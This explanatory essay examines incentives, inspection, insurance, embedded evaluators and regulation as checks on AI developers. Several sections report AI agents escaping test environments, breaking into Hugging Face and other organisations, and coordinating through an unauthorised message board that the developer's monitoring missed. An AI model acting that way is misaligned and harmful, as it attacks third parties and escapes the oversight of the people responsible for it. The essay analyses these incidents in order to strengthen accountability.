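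Suppose a sale is worth 10 to the developer, building safely costs 4, commentators who guess are wrong half the time, and regulators do nothing. If every commentator guesses, a safe system sells no better than an unsafe one, so the developer builds an unsafe one and saves the 4. If a share *x* of commentators investigate, building safely brings in an extra 10*x* on average. The developer builds safely only if more than 40% of commentators investigate.

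Commentators have interests too. If a commentator gains 2 in reputation for a correct recommendation and loses 2 for a wrong one, guessing earns nothing on average. Investigating earns 2 minus the value of the resources it takes, so a commentator won't investigate if those resources are worth more than 2. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that governments and others who want safe AI have to consider what resources good commentary takes and how it is rewarded.

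They also consider commentators who investigate the regulator instead of the developer. Users then adopt a system if they learn that the regulator is doing its job. An unsafe system can still sell, so the developer builds safely only if the punishment for building unsafely would cost more than the safety work.

The model is a useful reply to anyone who thinks only a government can put pressure on developers. But it assumes that a developer can make a system safe by paying for it, and that a commentator who pays to investigate will always get the right answer. Each encounter also lasts one round, so a developer has no long-term reputation to protect. Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four parts with the same payoffs, which left these assumptions in place. The model addresses whether developers want to build safe systems, but the passenger also needs to know whether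 developers can tell when they have succeeded.

### When developers held back

In 2026, developers gave up time and probably money for safety several times. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after one of its unreleased models escaped its test environment. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported the restart.

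Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In November it said it would delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and more confidence that the model would behave as intended. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than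 100 others, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

These cases support two premises of the passenger's inference, that an operator acts on what it learns and that it can withdraw the machine. The best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI tested and held back after a bad result, as the operator in the worked example does when an informative check fails. The evidence about withdrawal is more limited, because delaying a model that nobody uses yet is much easier than taking one away from people who depend on it.

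Restraint is more convincing when it puts the developer at a disadvantage. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google did not wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

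Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, though. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentator asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened, since nobody else saw the original date or will see the new one. The commentator also notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors liked the delay.

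The same commentator still believes that Anthropic delayed something. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a company can get into legal trouble for making false statements there. This is a fairly good use of incentive-based trust, because Anthropic certainly knows whether it postponed a training run. It is much harder to know whether the run will be safe when it starts, and Anthropic could be honestly wrong about that.

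### When developers didn't know what their models were doing

OpenAI had a great deal to lose in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* puts the attack at roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to the board, and noticed this only after the attack. Trusting a system because its operator has much to lose assumes that the operator can tell a safe machine from an unsafe one, and that assumption failed here.

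The knowledge needed to prevent this incident was within reach, as it was in Knight Capital's trading disaster. OpenAI had a monitor that would probably have caught the agents in time, but wasn't using it. California also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks and tested models it knew to be dangerous in a badly secured environment. No court has tested these allegations. If OpenAI did ignore such signs, the premise that operators act on what they learn also failed.

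In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also complained that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. That complaint may be reasonable, but if every major developer has this problem, then having a lot to lose hasn't been enough to prevent it.

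The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had also breached three real organisations. The breaches, some as early as April, happened during wrongly configured security tests. An operator that fears failure should test its systems more, but here the tests caused the harm. This complicates the idea that a bigger stake leads to safer machines. A developer needs to know roughly how dangerous a model is before it can test the model safely, but it runs the tests partly to find that out.

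The problem also seems to have been common. According to the California Attorney General's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Many of those incidents may have been minor, but the office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about them.

### When developers had reasons to carry on or keep quiet

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

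This is the situation of the developer with 200 to lose, which is careful only if its rival is. Anthropic has a serious argument for the change, which is that the public might be no safer if one careful company stopped while less careful ones carried on. But outsiders can now infer less from Anthropic's decision to keep developing a model. Under the old promise, that decision was some evidence that it thought its safeguards were adequate. Under the new policy, it might continue even if it thought they were inadequate, because it believed stopping would only help a worse competitor. This weakens the premise that an operator will act on the dangers it learns of.

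The policy doesn't perfectly predict what Anthropic does. Amodei says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of its lead. The November delay didn't depend on rivals doing the same either. A promise would still be more useful to outsiders than a series of good decisions, because they could plan around a promise.

Developers can also gain by saying nothing. Hindustan Times reports that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that the revelations about OpenAI's agents included the hacking of an Australian government website. California alleges that the agents also got into government databases containing sensitive health information.

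Some delay in disclosing a breach is reasonable, since a company needs time to work out what happened and may not want to reveal a weakness before the victims can fix it. But McBrayer's warning about interested speakers applies here, because the company could lose customers if the breach became known. A company that can hide breaches well also has less to fear from them, which weakens the premise that the operator loses something when its machine fails.

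In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean towards transparency even when it wasn't sure an incident was significant. California claims the company has since answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

### Why developers ask for rules

Many people inside these companies don't think the companies' own interests are enough. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of leading AI companies, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026). Mowshowitz describes the statement as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown.

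Employees' pay often depends on how well their company does, so most signatories probably had little to gain financially from a slowdown. That makes their concern more credible, for the same reason that Airbus was credible when it announced a weakness in its own aircraft. They also know more than outsiders about how their companies work. But signing was voluntary, so the list doesn't show what a typical employee thinks.

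In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow down AI improvements so that safety work could keep up. His reasons included the attack on Hugging Face and the fact that AI had begun to help build its own successors. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk said Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Amodei wanted companies to set common standards voluntarily while governments worked on laws, though he noted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

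By November he was asking for much more specific laws. Mynavi News describes a proposed waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Authorities would also have the power to stop training or release if a model didn't meet safety standards. Amodei would keep the existing rules on civil liability, so a company that followed the new regulations could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. (Regulators would also require audits and give outside evaluators access to companies' internal work.)

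On the same day, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers followed comparable standards. A developer with 200 to lose would make the same complaint. It would be careful if it could be sure the others would be too, but otherwise it would be giving up its position for nothing. A law that binds everyone could give it that assurance. It could also increase what the developer would lose in an accident, so that it would be careful even without that assurance.

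In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and had cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example is close to the original case for trusting developers, since it suggests that a company will hold back its own product if it finds a problem. The delay is some evidence that Meta acts on the problems it finds, but it isn't evidence about the problems Meta misses or about what a more reckless competitor would do.

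Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects to regulation as the remedy. Freedom Bunker reports that he thinks Amodei worries a lot about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let those companies write the rules and keep out newcomers.

His second objection deserves to be taken seriously, because a company that is already ahead might like a rule that makes everyone wait. Some details don't fit that motive well. Amodei's proposals apply to companies at or near the front of the field, and he wants to let states pass stricter laws. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for a single weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. But a start-up catching up with the leaders would also have to follow the rules, and Anthropic would have an advantage in knowing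 how to comply.

Even if the developers' motives are entirely good, their proposals can't meet all of the passenger's needs. In the example of the race, both developers know that being careful cuts the chance of an accident from 25% to 5%. Real developers don't have such numbers. A law can make them spend another 60 days studying a model. That would be very valuable if they knew what signs of danger to look for, but otherwise they might spend the time running more tests that a dangerous model would also pass.

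## How can stakes and inspection support each other?

A company that finds a dangerous fault in its own system can pay to fix it or say nothing. Its choice depends partly on how likely others are to find the fault. An inspector who misses most faults can therefore still make the company more careful, as long as the company would lose enough from the ones the inspector catches.

### When hiding a fault doesn't pay

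The economist Gary Becker worked out the basic calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let G be what a company gains by hiding a fault, F the penalty if someone discovers it, and p the chance that someone does. On average, hiding the fault doesn't pay if

p × F > G,

which is the same as

p > G / F.

Suppose an airline would save $10 million by hiding a fault instead of repairing it, but would face a $100 million penalty if caught. The airline does better to repair the fault if the chance of discovery is above 10%. If it can pay only $40 million, the chance must be above 25%, which is an example of the judgment-proof problem. An airline with less than $10 million would hide the fault even if it were certain to be caught.

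So inspection doesn't have to be complete. A regulator who examined one aircraft in five, and spotted 80% of the hidden faults in those, would catch 16% of all hidden faults. That would be enough to deter the first airline, though not the one with $40 million. Some inspection is still needed, because a penalty would make no difference if nobody could ever discover the fault.

The formula covers only faults the company knows about. A penalty for hiding them may give the company a reason not to look for them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found Japan's nuclear industry encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima disaster. A penalty works better if it also applies to companies that failed to look.

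It also helps if operators face milder consequences for admitting a mistake than for getting caught. American pilots, for example, can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake if they promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for the US government to set up a similar database for AI incidents.

### Deposits and proofs in outsourced computing

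Engineers have built Becker's condition into some arrangements for outsourced computing. Suppose a hospital pays a firm to run a large AI model on the hospital's scans. The firm could save money by secretly running a smaller one, and the hospital would struggle to notice.

In an "optimistic" scheme, the firm puts down a deposit and publishes its result. Everyone treats the result as correct unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period. If a challenger shows that it is wrong, the firm loses the deposit, and the challenger usually receives part of it.

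A referee doesn't have to repeat the whole computation to settle a dispute. The firm and the challenger first compare their results at the halfway point. If they agree there, the error must be in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until they reach a single step, and the referee carries out only that step. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. (Different computers can round numbers slightly differently, so the designers of such a scheme also have to fix the arithmetic exactly. Otherwise two honest parties could get different answers.)

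The deposit keeps the firm honest only because other people can recompute the result, and they need a reason to do so. If checking a result costs $1 and a successful challenge pays $100, checking is worthwhile only when at least one result in a hundred is wrong. If the deposit makes every firm honest, the checkers earn nothing and give up, and cheating becomes profitable again. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed a solution in *A Scalable Verification Solution for Blockchains* (2017). Their scheme occasionally makes a firm submit a wrong answer on purpose and rewards whoever catches it, so checkers can earn money even when every firm is honest.

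Government inspectors can face a similar problem. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) that a bigger fine may not reduce offending, because the police can respond by checking less often. In his model, the amount of offending depends on what makes checking worthwhile for the police, which the size of the fine doesn't affect. A rule that fixes the number of inspections in advance avoids this problem.

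In a proof-based scheme, the firm supplies a short mathematical proof that its output came from running a particular model on a particular input, so nobody has to put down a deposit or repeat the work. The hospital can check the proof far more quickly than it could run the model, and it is practically impossible to make a convincing proof of a false result. The drawback is that proofs take a long time to produce. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their method took just under 15 minutes to produce one for a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas such a model normally answers in seconds.

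Both schemes can show that a firm ran the model it said it would run. That would help customers of AI providers, who generally can't tell whether the model they are using is the one that passed the tests. But neither scheme shows that the model is safe. A proof of this kind could have confirmed that the JetBlue aircraft's flight computer was running L104, but it would not have revealed L104's weakness to radiation.

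### Who checks the inspectors?

Inspecting a model or a factory for safety requires judgement, and the inspector may gain by being lenient. This is a familiar worry about auditors, because the companies they audit often choose and pay them.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have environmental audits, and each factory hired its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator for two years, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things:

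- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories were above the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot). Engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% were. Auditors had therefore reported at most about 12% of the violations.

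Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just due to the new system attracting more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

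The regulator could already close a factory that broke the rules, or have its water and electricity cut off. The experiment made the regulator more likely to learn of violations, and that was enough to change what the factories did, even without harsher penalties.

We can't tell from this which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced nearly all of them together. Engineers also know how to measure the dust coming out of a factory chimney, so they could tell when an auditor had lied. With AI models, however, if an evaluator reports that a model has no hidden aims, nobody has a more reliable test to check the report against. Changing who pays the evaluators would remove a reason for them to lie, but they could still make honest mistakes.

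### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer seems well suited to be an inspector because it loses its own money if it overlooks a danger. Trout and colleagues recount that American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

Shavell's electricity company had too little to lose to justify spending $9 million to cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%. Insurance can solve this problem. Suppose the law requires the company to buy insurance for the full $1 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $50 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. Spending $9 million saves the company $40 million in premiums, so it takes the precaution.

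But as Shavell warned, this fails if the insurer can't tell whether the company took the precaution, because the premium will be the same either way.

Whether insurers reduce accidents overall is an open question. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines their mixed record. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. But they have also underpriced risky policies to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper or hide information. Trout expects insurance to do the most good for rare catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because the market punishes companies least for those.

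Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so some caution is sensible (the company didn't fund the research). But the article recommends legally requiring major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, rather than leaving the problem to the market. It would prefer that they do this through a single specialised insurer that they own together.

There is a good argument for having only one insurer. A developer that can shop around will tend to pick the cheapest offer, which may come from whichever insurer has most underestimated the danger. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse. If the developers shared one insurer, each would help pay for the others' accidents and would want to know how careful they were, as the nuclear companies did when they founded INPO. Trout would also forbid a developer to insure itself through a company it alone owns, an arrangement that would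 add no independent inspector.

For now, few insurers inspect AI closely. Trout and colleagues, who include people from insurance companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that don't mention AI, and insurers haven't priced it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the insurance market Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so this is only a hint that underwriters are too relaxed.

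Insurers normally base premiums on past claims. This works badly for AI because by the time an insurer has several years of claims, its customers are using different models. Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums partly on how well a system does in tests. This could tie what an operator stands to lose more closely to the results of inspection, but any flaws in the tests would carry over to the premiums.

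Accidents may also happen all at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will very rarely face more than 20 claims. If all the customers use the same AI model and any fault in it would affect them all, the average is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the insurer will owe $1 billion. This is a realistic concern because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

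Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they cooperate, but that the worst risks would still need a special mutual insurer or government support. Nuclear power in the United States offers a precedent, since the law limits operators' liability to the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit how much harm an accident can do. Above the cap, the operator's stake stops growing, so only inspection can make the operator more careful.

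### Claims that outsiders can check

An inspector also needs something definite to inspect. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommends that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. It notes that people trust aircraft manufacturers because of the laws, institutions and technology that surround flying, not because of advertisements about safety.

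An outsider can check a specific claim such as "we ran our monitor on every training run and security test this year" without knowing how to look inside a neural network, but can't verify "we take safety seriously." An auditor who compared a list of OpenAI's tests with a list of what its monitor covered could have noticed the gap before the Hugging Face attack.

Some of what an AI inspector needs to know is ordinary, such as whether the company followed its own procedures, whether someone read the warnings and whether the backup worked. Knight Capital and OceanGate would both have failed such an inspection. It can show that a company has neglected checks it already knows how to make, though it can't show that a model is safe.

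Brundage and colleagues don't claim that this is enough. They say that evidence can't settle every important claim and that governments still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. They also acknowledge that somebody has to pay for audits, whether developers, the wider industry or taxpayers. They describe one option, a "regulatory market", in which a government decides what level of safety it wants and private inspectors compete to achieve it. They suggest that auditors' concern for their reputations can help keep them honest, as it does in financial accounting. But under the old system in Gujarat, a reputation for leniency may have helped auditors win business.

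### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside testers used to see models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while the company is still training it or using it internally, and the amount of harm may depend on the company's monitoring as well as on the model.

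In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with similar access to employees. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the non-profit organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, began in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It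 can require METR to remove certain narrow kinds of information, but METR can complain publicly if it thinks Anthropic has made it remove too much.

These are much stronger terms than Anthropic gives its other evaluators. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing what Anthropic's risk report says about chemical and biological weapons, and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's version followed in November. It chose four organisations and gave each a particular job:

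- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.
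- Goodfire is using interpretability to monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

This work is useful, but it isn't what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

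The rule about employees may discourage the people an inspector most needs to hear from. An OpenAI engineer who knew of something like the MCAS simulator result, which never reached Boeing's regulator, might hesitate to come forward if the company would learn that she wanted to talk. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing in an outside collaboration. He thinks the firings could make others more cautious, whether or not they were justified.

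Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That was the central purpose of Amodei's proposal, and it is probably the question outsiders can best answer.

The terms on publishing are better. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits on its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the agreement. If Apollo reports that it found no sign of subversion but couldn't examine half the training records, readers will know not to conclude much from the result.

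To expose a hidden fault, evaluators have to see the relevant evidence, recognise what it means and publish it convincingly. Suppose they have a 50% chance of seeing the evidence, a 60% chance of recognising it if they do, and an 80% chance of then publishing it convincingly. Their overall chance of exposing the fault is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%. Under Becker's condition, the company with $10 million to gain and $40 million to lose is deterred only if that chance exceeds 25%, so 24% is just too low. If better access raised the chance of seeing the evidence to 70%, the overall chance would be about 34%, and hiding the fault would no longer pay.

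The middle number is the hardest to improve because it depends on how well people can recognise a deceptive model. Nobody can get better at that just by deciding to, the way a company can decide to hand over its messages and training records tomorrow.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat did. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has acknowledged the social ties. Gyges thinks many of its staff would have to withdraw if they were financial auditors.

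Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but it would have to do so publicly, soon after promising to be accountable. Investors and customers would probably wonder what METR had found. The threat of embarrassment gives METR some protection, but that protection is weak when METR is quietly negotiating over access or renewing an agreement.

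Money seems to be less of a problem for METR than it was for Gujarat's auditors. METR said in earlier reports that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they are evaluating. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team works separately from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

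Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

None of these arrangements includes a second inspector who repeats some of the first one's work, which was probably important in Gujarat. METR is now working at both companies, so it could at least notice if one had much weaker safeguards than the other. But if METR's methods can't detect some kind of problem, METR will miss it at both companies.

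The comparison with banks also offers limited reassurance, because the largest American banks already had government examiners working inside them before 2008, and those examiners mostly didn't see the crisis coming. They also had more power than METR does, because a bank regulator can order a bank to change its practices. METR and Apollo can only publish what they find and leave customers, courts, investors and governments to react.

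### Promises and laws

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to receive their reports and make sure any problems get fixed.

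The companies will arrange their own audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A bad finding goes to the board committee, which is supposed to act on it, but the accord isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but didn't sign.

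Even so, the accord may have had some effect. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced its four assessors.

A voluntary standard can also become expensive to ignore, because courts look at more than common practice when they decide whether a company was negligent. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which the court found it negligent for a tugboat to have no working radio receiver. Many tugboats had none, but a radio cost very little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards for AI already carry some legal weight for the same reason.

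Inspection could partly restore the liability that opacity weakens. A victim who can't show which test would have revealed the fault would still have a much easier case if the developer had skipped an audit that its competitors carried out, or had ignored a bad report. Inspection can therefore increase both what an operator stands to lose and the chance that it will lose it.

Laws can also make inspection and liability work against each other. In 2025, the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a bill to let the state's attorney general approve private organisations that would certify AI models. The original bill would have let developers use a model's certificate as a defence if somebody injured by the model sued. This would have rewarded developers for submitting to inspection, but left them with less to lose once they had passed. The public might still have gained overall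 if the certifiers' tests were informative. But if unsafe models could pass too, a certificate would be weak evidence of safety, and developers would still have less to fear from an accident.

The scheme would then depend on the certifiers, and developers would have a reason to look for a lenient one. The attorney general's power to withdraw approval was meant to prevent that. Another California bill from 2025, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report them for misconduct. This could help expose auditors who lie or have conflicts of interest, but it would help less with auditors who carefully follow the accepted methods and miss a danger those methods can't detect.
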